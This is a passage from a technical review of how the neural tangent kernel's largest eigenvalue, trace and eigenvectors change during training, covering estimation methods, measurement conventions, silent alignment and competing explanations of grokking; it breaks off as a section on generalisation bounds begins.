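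The Lanczos method uses the same products but keeps the earlier vectors. After k products, it finds the unit-length combination u of v, Θv, …, Θᵏ⁻¹v that maximises uᵀΘu. This only requires the eigenvalues of a k × k matrix. In exact arithmetic, its estimate is never worse than that of power iteration from the same start. In the example, two products give exactly 9, while power iteration gives 8.90.

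Estimating the trace takes even less computation. If the entries of z are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, the average of ‖Jᵀz‖² is the trace, so a few backward passes give an estimate.

### The pseudo-NTK

Mohamadi and colleagues shrink the kernel itself. They replace the O outputs for each input by the single number

s(x) = (f₁(x) + … + f_O(x))/√O

and compute the NTK of s, which they call the pseudo-NTK. It has n rows instead of nO, so it needs O² times less memory. For CIFAR-10 that means about 18 gigabytes.

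The idea works at the start of training because the output weights of the classes are independent Gaussian variables, so their sum divided by √O has the same distribution as the weights of any one class. In a wide network the gradients of different class scores are also nearly orthogonal, so Θ is close to O separate copies of one n × n kernel. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that, for fully connected ReLU networks of width m and any fixed pair of inputs, the relative error in λ_max at the start of training is at most of order 1/√m with high probability.

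The proof does not cover trained networks, so the two kernels were compared on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images after 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs. The comparison used a fully connected network, a plain convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet, each at several widths and trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Before training, wider networks had a smaller relative error in λ_max. The approximation tended to get worse with training, though not steadily. These results give only the relative difference between the two kernels' λ_max, not how much either value grew.

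The pseudo-NTK's largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the true λ_max, because any unit-length pattern over inputs in the pseudo-NTK corresponds to a unit-length pattern in Θ that weights all classes equally. The pseudo-NTK does not measure how sensitive the differences between class scores are to the parameters. The cross-entropy gradient acts only on those differences, because its derivatives with respect to one input's scores sum to zero, so the pseudo-NTK could miss part of the growth that training causes.

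When Mohamadi and colleagues fitted the targets with each kernel in turn, the two sets of predictions were almost the same after 50 epochs, even though the kernels' largest eigenvalues had not converged.

### Conventions that change the reported value

Two papers can report very different values of λ_max for the same network, for several reasons:

- Some divide by n and others do not. Without the division, a value for 1,000 images can be almost eight times the value for 128.
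- In the usual parametrisation λ_max starts out proportional to the width, while in that of Jacot and colleagues it does not depend on width.
- For a network with several outputs, some papers keep every row of J, some use a single class score, and others use the pseudo-NTK.
- Some compute the kernel on training images and others on test images, often on a small sample.
- Batch normalisation in training mode makes each output depend on the other images in its batch, so Θ depends on how the batches are formed.

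λ_max/n still depends somewhat on sample size. With 5 on the diagonal of Θ and 4 elsewhere, it is 5 for one input, 4.5 for two and 4.001 for a thousand. On average, small random samples overstate the full dataset's λ_max/n. This is because JᵀJ/n for the full dataset is the average of the same matrix over random samples, and the largest eigenvalue of an average is never more than the average of the largest eigenvalues. The trace divided by n does not have this bias.

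The ratio of λ_max at the end of training to λ_max at the start is easier to compare than λ_max itself, because constant factors cancel. The ratio still depends on the network's width and starting weights.

### Where λ_max itself has been followed

Direct measurements show that λ_max/n kept rising late in training in Cohen and colleagues' classifiers but fell at large step sizes in Lewkowycz and colleagues' networks.

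Wang, Engel and colleagues, in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, compared all the eigenvalues of Θ before and after training. They used a two-layer tanh network with 1,500 hidden units and 2,000 random inputs of 1,000 coordinates each. The targets came from a known function with added noise. All four runs started from the same weights:

| Optimiser | Step size | Eigenvalues of Θ after training | Test error |
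|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | Distribution unchanged | 0.364 |
| SGD | 0.1 | Distribution unchanged | 0.369 |
| SGD | 22 | One outlier above the rest | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Several outliers and a heavy tail | 0.211 |

A tanh network without biases starts without the usual outlier eigenvalue, so the outlier in the third run came from training. Its eigenvector lined up with the structure of the target function, which makes this a clear case of learning creating a large eigenvalue. The same network trained on the same data with small steps produced no such outlier.

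Wang and colleagues also proved part of the result for small steps. They let the numbers of inputs, coordinates and hidden units grow in proportion and trained only the first layer by gradient descent. Over any fixed number of steps, with a step size that does not grow with n, the change in every eigenvalue tends to zero in this limit. For training to convergence, they proved under further conditions that the total change in Θ stays below a constant. This bound keeps the overall distribution of eigenvalues the same in the limit, but a single eigenvalue such as λ_max can still move.

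The network is small and the data are synthetic. Wang and colleagues report similar patterns in conventional networks trained on real data.

### Does the kernel slow down after a few epochs?

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, carried out the best-known study of the timing. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using SGD with momentum, and measured how far the kernel had moved between two times by

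distance = 1 − ⟨Θ, Θ′⟩/(‖Θ‖_F‖Θ′‖_F),

where the brackets multiply two matrices entry by entry and add up the results. The distance is zero if the kernels are proportional to each other. Dividing the distance between kernels 0.4 epochs apart by the time between them gives what Fort and colleagues call the kernel velocity.

The velocity was high at first, dropped within two or three epochs and then stayed low and roughly constant. The same happened with a constant step size, so cuts to the step size did not cause the slowdown.

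Fort and colleagues also copied the network during training and trained the two copies on different random batches. When they made the copies in the first couple of epochs, the straight line between the two final sets of weights crossed a region of high error. This barrier disappeared when they made the copies later, and the change coincided with the drop.

To test how useful the kernel was at each stage, they also trained the network normally up to some epoch, then replaced it with its linear approximation and trained that instead. Switching after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the error of switching at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same error as training the full network to the end.

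None of this measures λ_max. The distance does not depend on the kernel's scale. In the two-layer linear model with a single input, for example, Θ is a single number, so the distance is always zero, even when λ_max grows a hundredfold. The velocity also exaggerates any slowdown, because for small changes the distance is about half the square of the angle between the kernels. If the rate at which a kernel turns halves, its measured velocity falls to a quarter.

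### The objection from logarithmic axes

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran argue in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) that the apparent change of pace depends on how one plots the data. They trained a convolutional network on 64,000 synthetic images of dogs and horses, using squared loss and SGD with momentum. At various points in training they extracted the kernel, fitted it to the whole training set and measured its test error.

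On log-log axes, the test error stayed almost flat for about 140 batches, or roughly half an epoch. It then fell along a nearly straight line until the training error was below 5%, which took 32 epochs. Vyas and colleagues found no later point where the improvement slowed. A plot with one point per epoch would miss the flat stretch.

A straight line on log-log axes is a power law, which looks like a fast start followed by a slow phase on ordinary axes. Suppose the error is proportional to t⁻⁰·³, where t counts batches. It then halves between batches 140 and 1,400, and again by batch 14,000. The second halving takes ten times as long, although the error follows the same power law throughout. Vyas and colleagues therefore regard their data as compatible with those of Fort and colleagues and dispute only the idea of two distinct phases.

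The kernel at the end of training also depends on the amount of training data. Vyas and colleagues trained the network on between 1,000 and 1,024,000 images, extracted the final kernel each time and fitted it to 500 images. The kernel's test accuracy kept improving as the original training set grew.

Mohamadi and colleagues also disagree that the kernel changes little after the first epochs. They fitted the pseudo-NTK to all of CIFAR-10 at several stages of training, whereas Fort and colleagues had used 500 images for the kernel. In the convolutional networks and Wide ResNets, the kernel was still changing at epoch 150, after the training error had vanished. In the fully connected networks and some of the ResNet-18s, it changed little after epoch 50.

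These two objections rest on the kernel's predictions, which depend only weakly or not at all on its scale. If we multiply Θ by a constant and fit the targets exactly, starting from zero, the predictions stay the same. Steady improvement in these predictions is therefore not evidence that λ_max grows steadily.

### A kernel that keeps moving within a cone

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, also measured the kernel distance, using standard image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared the kernels at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations with later kernels. In each case, the distance rose and then levelled off. The kernel kept changing but stayed within a limited range of directions, which they call a cone.

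This adds information beyond the velocity, because a kernel can keep the same velocity over short intervals without getting steadily further from where it was, if its movements partly cancel.

The late movement still helped. Zhou and colleagues switched from ordinary to linearised training at different points in runs of 10,000 iterations, and later switches generally gave better test accuracy, especially after iteration 2,000. Fort and colleagues had found that, after the first few epochs, linearised training did about as well as ordinary training with a very small step size. The two findings are compatible if much of the late benefit comes from taking steps of the usual, larger size.

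*On the Cone Effect* also includes a counterexample, in which the kernel kept changing throughout training with no clear division into two phases. In image classifiers, then, the kernel often changes quickly at first and more slowly later, but not always.

*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) links the timing to how sensitive training is to small changes in the weights. The experiments trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, using SGD with momentum. Two copies of a network trained on identical batches, but one received a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ to its weights at a chosen moment. When VGG-16 was perturbed before about iteration 2,500, the two final networks had a high loss barrier between them and disagreed on many predictions. Later perturbations had little effect. In ResNet-20, this drop in sensitivity came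 between iterations 100 and 500, at about the same time as the kernel began to change more slowly.

(This perturbation differs from the parameter noise that λ_max describes. λ_max gives the immediate effect on the predictions, while Zhou and colleagues measured how far the effect had grown after thousands of further steps.)

The kernel can stay within a cone while its predictions keep improving along a power law. One likely reason is that the kernel distance depends on the squares of the eigenvalues, so the largest ones count most. In the MNIST kernel of Jacot and colleagues, the first eigenvalue counts about 1,800 times as much as the second. Changes along eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues can therefore improve the fit a great deal while barely changing the distance. If so, the dispute is mostly about which property of the kernel to follow, and it does not settle how λ_max grows.

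### Trace and entropy across architectures

The trace does register changes of scale. Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Collective variables of neural networks*, tracked it together with the entropy of the eigenvalues,

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = λᵢ/trace.

The entropy is low when a few eigenvalues dominate and high when many are of similar size.

They followed dense and convolutional networks on MNIST, a dense network that predicts cars' fuel consumption, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a transformer that labels parts of speech in ancient Greek, a graph network that predicts properties of molecules, an autoencoder that reproduces MNIST digits, and an agent that learns to play the video game Pong. In all of them the trace rose over the later part of training, and in the smaller networks it often rose as the loss fell. In the graph network and the autoencoder, the trace dipped before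 it rose. Wider and deeper dense networks had a larger trace both before training and after 100 epochs.

Tovey and colleagues conclude that a new example with a large loss would change a network more if it arrived late in training. This fits the equation for the outputs, in which Θ multiplies the derivative of the loss.

The entropy changed less consistently across networks. In most of the MNIST networks, it fell at first along with the loss, then stayed low in small networks and rose again in larger ones. In the ResNet-18, the transformer and the other large models, it rose without an initial fall. However, Tovey and colleagues measured these models only once every 10 to 1,000 epochs, so they could have missed a short early fall.

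In the Pong agent, the entropy and the trace both jumped after about 1,000 episodes, one episode before the agent began to earn positive rewards. The jump was clearer in the entropy. This is suggestive, but comes from a single game.

The two quantities together put limits on λ_max. No pᵢ is larger than λ_max/trace, so S is at least −log(λ_max/trace), and therefore

trace/eˢ ≤ λ_max ≤ trace.

In the two-input example, the entropy of 0.325 puts λ_max between 7.2 and 10, and its true value is 9. When the trace rises while the entropy falls, as in the early training of many small networks, the lower limit on λ_max must rise. When both rise, the extra sensitivity may be spread over many eigenvalues, and λ_max may have grown by much less than the trace. Tovey and colleagues plot the curves without stating growth factors, so their results establish the usual direction of the trace but not how much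 λ_max changes.

### How width and data change the growth

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) give a more quantitative account of the trace in *Beyond Scaling Curves*. They trained three- and four-layer dense ReLU networks on 100 images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, using cross-entropy and full-batch Adam. They computed the kernel on 128 test images and averaged over 20 random starts.

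After an initial phase, each tenfold drop in the training loss added about the same amount to the trace, whatever the width.

The earlier chain of weights roughly explains this. Once a classifier gets its training examples right, its loss falls roughly as e⁻ᶠ, where f is the margin between the correct score and the others, so f grows like the negative logarithm of the loss. With two layers, λ is proportional to f, so plotting λ against the negative logarithm of the loss gives a straight line. With three layers, the chain predicts that λ grows as f to the power 4/3, somewhat faster than the measured line.

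Wider networks started with a larger trace, so the same increase mattered less. Nikolaou and colleagues measured the relative growth

β = (trace at the lowest test loss − initial trace)/initial trace.

Beyond a certain width m, β fell roughly as m⁻⁰·⁸ in the three-layer networks and m⁻⁰·⁷ in the four-layer ones, so doubling the width cuts the relative growth by about 43% and 38% respectively. If the increase did not depend on width and the initial trace were proportional to width, β would fall as 1/m. The measured decline is a little slower than that.

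They also tracked an effective rank, which they defined as eˢ rather than as the trace divided by λ_max. In the two-input example, their definition gives 1.38 and the other gives 1.11. They rescale all gradients to the same length before computing the effective rank, so it can't be combined with their trace to bound λ_max. The effective rank fell during much of training. Its value at the lowest test loss rose with width as a power law and then levelled off, in most cases at about the width where β began to fall. Nikolaou and colleagues take this width as the point where feature learning starts to fade. It was about 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In the three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, the effective rank levelled off at a smaller width than the one where β began to fall.

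They point out that language models are much wider. The feed-forward layers of Mistral-7B, for example, have a width of 14,336. Their width doesn't imply that the kernels of language models hardly change, because β also depends on when training stops. The trace keeps rising as the loss falls, and with 100 training images the test loss reaches its minimum much earlier than it would with a larger dataset. The scaling of the weights matters too, because λ_max changes at every width under μP.

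Experiments by Nikolaou and colleagues with more data support this caution. In a second series, they fixed the network at four layers of only eight units each and increased the number of training images. The trace started at the same value but grew faster relative to the fall in the loss. The width at which growth fades should therefore increase with the amount of data, although they did not test wide networks on large datasets.

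The effective rank of these tiny networks fell with more data, probably because learning had to concentrate on a few useful directions. Nikolaou and colleagues found a different effect in larger networks. They trained a dense and a convolutional network on 2,000 images from four CIFAR-10 classes, and varied the number of distinct examples by replacing some images with noisy copies of others. The effective rank first fell and then rose, and it rose further when fewer of the images were copies.

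### Timing, size and exceptions

The table brings the measurements together. "No" in the third column means that the measured quantity does not determine λ_max.

| Source and networks | Quantity | λ_max itself? | When it changed and by how much | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues: CIFAR-10 classifiers | λ_max/n | Yes | Still rising late in training | The sharpness fell at the same time |
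| Lewkowycz and colleagues: MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, squared loss | λ_max/n | Yes | Almost constant early on at small step sizes | Fell at large step sizes |
| Wang and colleagues: two-layer network, synthetic data | All eigenvalues of Θ | Yes | An outlier appeared with large-step SGD, and a heavy tail with Adam | No visible change with small steps |
| Mohamadi and colleagues: four architectures, CIFAR-10 | Relative gap between λ_max of the pseudo-NTK and of Θ | Only as a gap | The gap tended to widen with training | Gives no growth factor |
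| Fort and colleagues: ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Kernel distance and velocity | No | Fast for 2–3 epochs, then slow and steady | Ignores scale |
| Vyas and colleagues: convolutional network, two classes | Test error of the extracted kernel | No | Flat for about 140 batches, then a power law | No later slowdown before training error fell below 5% |
| Zhou and colleagues: image classifiers | Kernel distance | No | Large changes for about 2,000 iterations, then movement within a cone | One case without two phases |
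| Zhou and colleagues: VGG-16 and ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Kernel distance and effect of tiny perturbations | No | Turning point near iteration 2,500 in VGG-16 and 100–500 in ResNet-20 | Image classification only |
| Tovey and colleagues: eight kinds of network and task | Trace and entropy | No | Trace rose, especially later in training | Early dips in the graph network and the autoencoder |
| Nikolaou and colleagues: dense networks, 100 images | Trace and effective rank | No | Equal increase in trace for each tenfold drop in loss | Relative growth faded beyond widths of about 500–1,000 |

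## Does growth of the largest eigenvalue mark the onset of learning?

A network can begin to learn at two different times in the same run. The training loss may stay flat before it first falls. Later, after the network has fitted its training data, its accuracy on new data may stay near chance for thousands of steps and then climb quickly. Power and colleagues first described this delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022.

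When the weights start small, growth of λ_max helps end a plateau in the training loss. The evidence on grokking mostly concerns the kernel's eigenvectors, and very little of it concerns λ_max.

### Leaving a plateau in the training loss

If all the weights are close to zero, so are the eigenvalues of Θ, and the outputs barely respond to training. In the solvable two-layer model, the output and λ_max then rise together. But that model has a single input, so its kernel has a size and no direction. A network with two inputs and one hidden unit has both:

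f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the outputs are aw₁ and aw₂, and the kernel is

Θ = a²I + wwᵀ.

The top eigenvector points along w, and λ_max is a² + ‖w‖². Let the targets be 2 and 0, and start all three weights at 0.01. The top eigenvector then gives both outputs equal weight, which puts it at 45 degrees to the target vector. While the outputs are still close to zero, gradient flow gives

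da/dt ≈ w₁, dw₁/dt ≈ a and dw₂/dt ≈ 0.

So a and w₁ grow exponentially, while w₂, which the targets do not need, stays where it was.

| Time | Loss | λ_max | Angle between top eigenvector and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 45° |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.011 | 8° |
| 5 | 0.23 | 2.1 | 0.4° |
| 8 | below 0.001 | 4.0 | below 0.1° |

By time 2 the top eigenvector has turned most of the way towards the targets, although the loss has fallen by only half a percent. After that, the kernel mainly grows. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan named this pattern silent alignment in 2021, because the kernel aligns with the target before the loss falls noticeably.

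The top eigenvector clearly turns before the loss falls, but whether λ_max also moves before the loss depends on the scale of the axis. On a logarithmic axis λ_max is far ahead, because it has grown about 37-fold by time 2. On a linear axis it is slightly behind. When λ_max has completed 1% of its eventual rise, the loss has completed 2% of its fall, and when λ_max is halfway, the loss has completed 75%.

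As in the solvable model, the growth helps reduce the loss. With a frozen kernel, the loss would take about 3,800 units of time to halve, instead of 4.5. But the residual also drives the growth, so neither the growth nor the fall in loss simply comes first.

Rescaling time separates the effect of λ_max from everything else. The rescaled time s increases at the rate λ_max/n, so it advances slowly while λ_max is small. Once the top eigenvector aligns with the targets, the residual obeys dr/ds = −r, and the first output is close to 2(1 − e⁻ˢ), which has no plateau as a function of s. The small value of λ_max therefore accounts for almost the entire delay in this network.

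### When silent alignment fails

Silent alignment needs small starting weights and inputs that are close to whitened. In the same small network, when the first output reaches 0.02, or 1% of its target, the top eigenvector is 4 degrees from the targets if the weights started at 0.01, but 35 degrees away if they started at 0.1. The angle is larger in the second case because the outputs began to move before a and w₁ had outgrown w₂. In the lazy regime, the kernel's eigenvectors barely rotate at all during training.

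If the inputs are instead (2, 0) and (0, 1) and both targets are 1, w at first grows along the sum of the inputs weighted by their targets, which is (2, 1). This makes the first output four times the second, although the two should be equal. To fit both targets, w must end up along (1, 2). The kernel therefore has to turn a second time while the loss is falling, so its alignment is no longer complete before learning becomes visible.

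Another difficulty is that the top eigenvector in ordinary networks is often nearly uniform from the start. If half the targets are 1 and half are −1, they have no component along a uniform vector, so the eigenvalue that matters for the task starts lower in the spectrum. In the MNIST kernel of Jacot and colleagues, the second eigenvalue could grow about 40-fold without overtaking the first, and none of that growth would show up in λ_max.

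Networks can also learn without a noticeable rise in λ_max, as the wide version of the solvable model does. Growth of λ_max therefore indicates that a plateau is ending only if the network started with small weights and the growing eigenvalue is the largest one.

### Grokking as a late departure from lazy training

In grokking, the training loss falls before the test loss does, so a small λ_max cannot fully explain the delay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that a network groks if it starts out lazy and learns features late. It first fits the training data using roughly its initial kernel. If that kernel suits the task badly, the network does poorly on new data. Its features keep changing slowly, and the test loss falls once they suit the task.

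This account requires the leading eigenvectors of the initial kernel to be poorly aligned with the targets, and training to begin in the lazy regime. The dataset must also be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that the test loss follows the training loss throughout.

Their main example is a network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (α/m) Σ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + εh²/2.

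The targets are ½(β·x)², where β is a fixed vector, and each input has d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d. The factor α scales the output, so a large α makes training lazy. The parameter ε controls how much weight the initial kernel gives to quadratic functions.

At the start of training, linear functions of the input have an eigenvalue of 1/d, while quadratic functions like the target have eigenvalues of order 1/d². The network therefore fits linear functions most easily, but these are useless for learning a quadratic target. With a frozen kernel, the network would need on the order of d² examples to learn the target, but with feature learning it needs only on the order of d. Grokking can occur when the number of examples is between these two values.

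Kumar and colleagues trained this network by plain gradient descent without weight decay. The test loss rose at first, because the network was fitting a linear function, and began to fall after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, as the weights lined up with β. Raising α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. Adjusting α also controlled grokking on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around at a fixed number p).

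They also tested the role of alignment directly by using a single eigenvector of the initial kernel as the targets. With the top eigenvector, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th, it never generalised. Generalisation is therefore delayed when the targets are far from the top of the spectrum but still close enough for the network to learn them from the available data.

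These experiments tracked alignment and not λ_max, but the formula for the kernel shows what λ_max does in the example. Suppose ε is well below one, so that linear functions have the largest eigenvalue at the start. In a network with zero test error, the weight vectors average to zero and the average of wwᵀ is ββᵀ/(αε). Up to a constant factor, the kernel is then

(x·x′)(1 + (ε/α)(β·x)(β·x′)).

Averaging over all possible inputs, linear functions still have the eigenvalue 1/d. The target function now has an eigenvalue of its own,

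3ε‖β‖²/(αd²).

With d = 100, ‖β‖² = 100 and ε = 0.5, these are 0.01 and 0.015/α. If α is 1, the target's eigenvalue ends as the largest, at 0.015, so λ_max is 50% higher than at the start. If α is 5, the target's eigenvalue ends at only 0.003, and λ_max ends at its starting value of 0.01. A larger α lengthens the delay before grokking and also makes λ_max less likely to grow at all.

### Was the kernel fixed before grokking?

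In 2024, Zheng and colleagues reported evidence against a literal reading of the lazy-to-rich account, which predicts that the kernel hardly changes until generalisation begins. They studied image classifiers with delayed generalisation. According to the summary in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), the kernel changed substantially before the test results improved, and the geometry of the network's internal representations tracked the improvement more closely. A large change in the kernel therefore does not by itself show that a network is about to generalise.

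Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Two Speeds of Learning* by dividing the network into an encoder, which produces the last hidden representation, and a readout, which turns that representation into scores. They studied modular addition with p = 113, the composition of permutations of five objects, and a task whose answer depends on three of forty binary inputs.

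One measure projects the representations onto randomly chosen dimensions and finds the smallest number that keeps the classes linearly separable at least half the time. Another fits a new linear classifier to the representations and compares its accuracy with that of the network's own readout. Before grokking, the representations were already improving gradually, while the readout was biased towards the training data. Test accuracy jumped later.

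This rules out an abrupt switch from no feature learning to feature learning. It is less of a problem for a gradual version of Kumar and colleagues' account, since α sets a rate of feature learning, which is above zero in any finite network.

The two groups disagree more sharply about MNIST. Kumar and colleagues count grokking there as support for their account, because it disappeared when they reduced α. Chou and colleagues argue that it is an artefact of unusual training settings. In their view, these settings damage the representations early in training, and the later rise in test accuracy is partly a recovery. If so, reducing α may have eliminated grokking by preventing that damage rather than by making delayed learning happen sooner.

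Their NTK measure uses only the last layer's contribution to the kernel, the inner products between hidden representations. They compare it with a matrix that records which examples share a label. This comparison measures direction rather than size and leaves out all earlier layers, so it can't show when λ_max grows.

### A residual that keeps reshaping the kernel

If the training data already fit, what keeps the kernel moving? Pracher and colleagues answer that weight decay prevents the residual from reaching zero. Their theory covers squared loss and homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^D. A ReLU network with D layers and no biases is one example. With a weight decay penalty of strength μ, gradient flow gives

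dr/dt = −(Θ/n + DμI)r − Dμy.

If Θ stays fixed, the fraction of the target that remains unfitted along eigenvector vᵢ settles at

Dμ/(λᵢ/n + Dμ).

With D = 2, μ = 0.01 and the normalised eigenvalues 4.5 and 0.5 from the earlier two-input example, training leaves 0.4% of the target unfitted along the top eigenvector and 3.8% along the other. Weight decay thus leaves the largest relative errors in the directions where the current kernel has its smallest eigenvalues.

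These errors keep changing the kernel. Pracher and colleagues follow one task direction u in a two-layer network, and assume that it stays close to an eigenvector of Θ and that other directions hardly affect it. Write Λ for uᵀΘu/n, the kernel's strength along u, and σ and y for the components of the residual and the targets. Then

dσ/dt ≈ −(Λ + 2μ)σ − 2μy and dΛ/dt ≈ −aσ − 2μΛ,

where a measures how strongly the residual changes the kernel. They assume that a is positive and roughly constant. The solvable two-layer model obeys the same equations exactly with a = 4f/m, which does become nearly constant once the output has settled.

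For positive y, the remaining residual is negative, so −aσ pushes Λ up while weight decay pulls it down. The two balance when

Λ = −μ + √(μ² + ay).

Along a direction unrelated to the targets, y is zero and Λ decays to zero. Weight decay therefore strengthens directions that start below their balancing value and weakens those that start above it. In the wide solvable network, weight decay lowered λ_max from 2 to 0.018. In this theory, λ_max can therefore fall during grokking while a smaller eigenvalue that matters for the task rises. The equations predict that λ_max will fall if the top eigenvector is unrelated to the targets.

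### Predictions and tests of the residual theory

After the initial fit, Λ changes on a timescale of 1/μ, or about 1/(ημ) steps of gradient descent. The delay before grokking should therefore halve if either the step size or the weight decay doubles. Raising the weight decay should shorten the delay only up to a point, because strong decay keeps Λ too low for the network to generalise, and still stronger decay prevents it from fitting even the training data.

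A smooth rise in Λ can still produce a sudden jump in test accuracy, even if nothing else in the kernel changes abruptly. The model gets a test example right once its score for the correct answer overtakes its scores for the others. Accuracy jumps if many examples reach this point at similar values of Λ.

The largest eigenvalue enters the theory only through the usual limit on the step size, which weight decay lowers to

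η < 2/(λ_max/n + 2μ).

Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 two-layer networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of step size η and weight decay μ. Among those that grokked, the time to reach 10% test accuracy was roughly proportional to 1/(ημ). The time to reach 80% accuracy scaled the same way in a grid of 1,890 small transformers, although transformers are not homogeneous. The boundary between networks that grokked and networks that only memorised also had about the predicted shape.

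That agreement is weaker evidence that the kernel grew than it may appear. Pracher and colleagues inferred the starting and threshold values of Λ from the boundary itself, and the two fitted values differ by only about 0.03%. They also had to slow the predicted growth by a factor of about 25. So they treat the fit as a test of how the delay depends on η and μ, not as a measurement of how much the kernel grew. The scaling is not specific to feature learning either. As they point out, ridge regression, whose features never change, can also grok after a delay proportional to 1/(ημ).

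More direct evidence comes from a network trained on addition modulo 97. Pracher and colleagues rescaled the kernel to remove its overall size and found that the periodic patterns a network needs for modular addition grew stronger between steps 3,000 and 20,000. Training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time.

They then intervened on the kernel. In each of 40 pairs of networks with the same starting weights and data, one network received an extra penalty during the first 3,000 steps, which pushed its kernel towards that of a trained teacher network. On average, the penalised networks reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps, compared with 20,200 for their partners. The penalty had ended long before then, so the early change in the kernel was very probably the cause. This is good evidence that better alignment makes grokking happen earlier. But the penalty acted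 on a kernel rescaled to have ones on its diagonal, so the experiment leaves open whether a larger λ_max would have the same effect.

### A gap in the spectrum after modular addition

In modular addition, we can also see which eigenvalues change. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 29. This network is known to solve the task using waves such as cos(2πka/29), where a is an input number and k is a whole number.

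After training, the eigenvalues of the kernel for a single output class formed two blocks of 56, each ending in a sharp drop. The eigenvectors of the upper block matched waves in the separate input numbers a and b, and those of the lower block matched waves in a + b and a − b. The lower block scored 26.5 out of a possible 28 for agreement with the waves in a + b, while random directions scored about 1.8.

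The upper block was there before training began, so it gives no information about the onset of learning. Each input encodes a and b by setting one entry to 1 for each number, so two examples share first-layer weights only if they have an input number in common. Together with the symmetry of the task, this produces waves in a and b even when the weights are random.

The lower block did change with learning. Test accuracy rose rapidly between about epochs 75 and 100. The match between the block's eigenvectors and waves in a + b improved smoothly over training, and fastest near the start of that rise. The gap below the block appeared only at the grokking transition. *Progress Report* (Lin, 2026) describes the gap as developing after the network had learned the waves in a + b. The eigenvectors therefore began to turn before the gap opened, so the gap is unlikely to have caused learning.

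λ_max is a single eigenvalue, much larger than those in either block. It is probably the outlier with a nearly uniform eigenvector that networks tend to have from the start. Someone tracking only λ_max could therefore miss the lower block appearing.

In a one-layer transformer on the same task, Lin found clear gaps from some random starts but not others. The layers' kernels differed in size by orders of magnitude, so the spectrum of the full kernel mostly reflected the largest one, and Lin examined each layer's kernel separately. The leading eigenvectors matched the waves that the transformer used even though the gaps were inconsistent, so they are a more reliable sign of what the network has learned than a gap is.

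Lin later tried to explain the gap and the turning eigenvectors using mean-field theory, which describes the statistical distribution of a network's weights instead of each weight. Lin hoped to learn whether both might occur beyond modular arithmetic. In November 2026, Lin announced that using the kernel's eigenvectors to identify features was no longer a priority. The gap remains an observation about a small network whose solution was already known, so it is premature to treat it as a general marker of learning.

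### What would settle the timing

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Chopra, 2026) is a good model for the missing experiment, although it studied the effective rank of the weight matrices rather than the largest eigenvalue. Chopra asked whether a fall in this rank causes grokking. Transformers trained on modular arithmetic all memorised their training data within 250 steps but first reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The rank fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached that accuracy, however late that was. It fell far less in networks that memorised without grokking.

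Chopra also forced some of the weight matrices to have low rank, which delayed grokking or, in 15 of 20 runs with a restricted embedding, prevented it. The fall in rank therefore accompanies grokking without causing it. The wide spread of onset times matters here because two quantities that both change late in one run may be otherwise unrelated.

The same experiment for λ_max would compute it by power iteration at closely spaced checkpoints, on a fixed set of training inputs and a fixed set of test inputs. It should also record yᵀΘy/‖y‖², the kernel's strength along the targets, since this can grow while λ_max stays constant. Computing λ_max separately for each layer would show whether one layer hides changes in the others.

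The same rule should define the onset for every quantity, such as the time at which it has completed 5% of its total change. Otherwise, plotting λ_max on a logarithmic axis and the loss on an ordinary one can make one appear to change before the other when it does not. The loss is also a better measure of onset than accuracy, which stays flat until individual predictions cross a decision threshold. In Chopra's experiment, for example, defining the onset as 95% test accuracy places it near the end of the rise in accuracy, so the lag behind the start of that rise is longer than 900 steps.

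One can test whether λ_max affects the timing by plotting the test loss against the clock s, which advances at the rate λ_max/n. If the delay disappears, as the plateau did in the small network above, slow growth of λ_max can explain it. If the delay remains, λ_max did not cause it, and a poorly aligned kernel is a more likely reason.

An intervention on λ_max would give stronger evidence. A penalty could hold λ_max near its starting value while leaving the eigenvectors free to turn, and each penalised network could be compared with an unpenalised one that has the same data and starting weights. This would be a better test than changing the step size, which under gradient flow changes only how fast the network moves along the same path. If both networks grok at the same value of s, growth of λ_max is a by-product. If the penalised network groks at a larger s, or never, the growth does more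 than speed up training.

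## How does sensitivity to parameter noise enter a generalisation guarantee?

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how badly a trained network can do on new data. It has the form

expected loss on new data ≤ training loss + complexity term,

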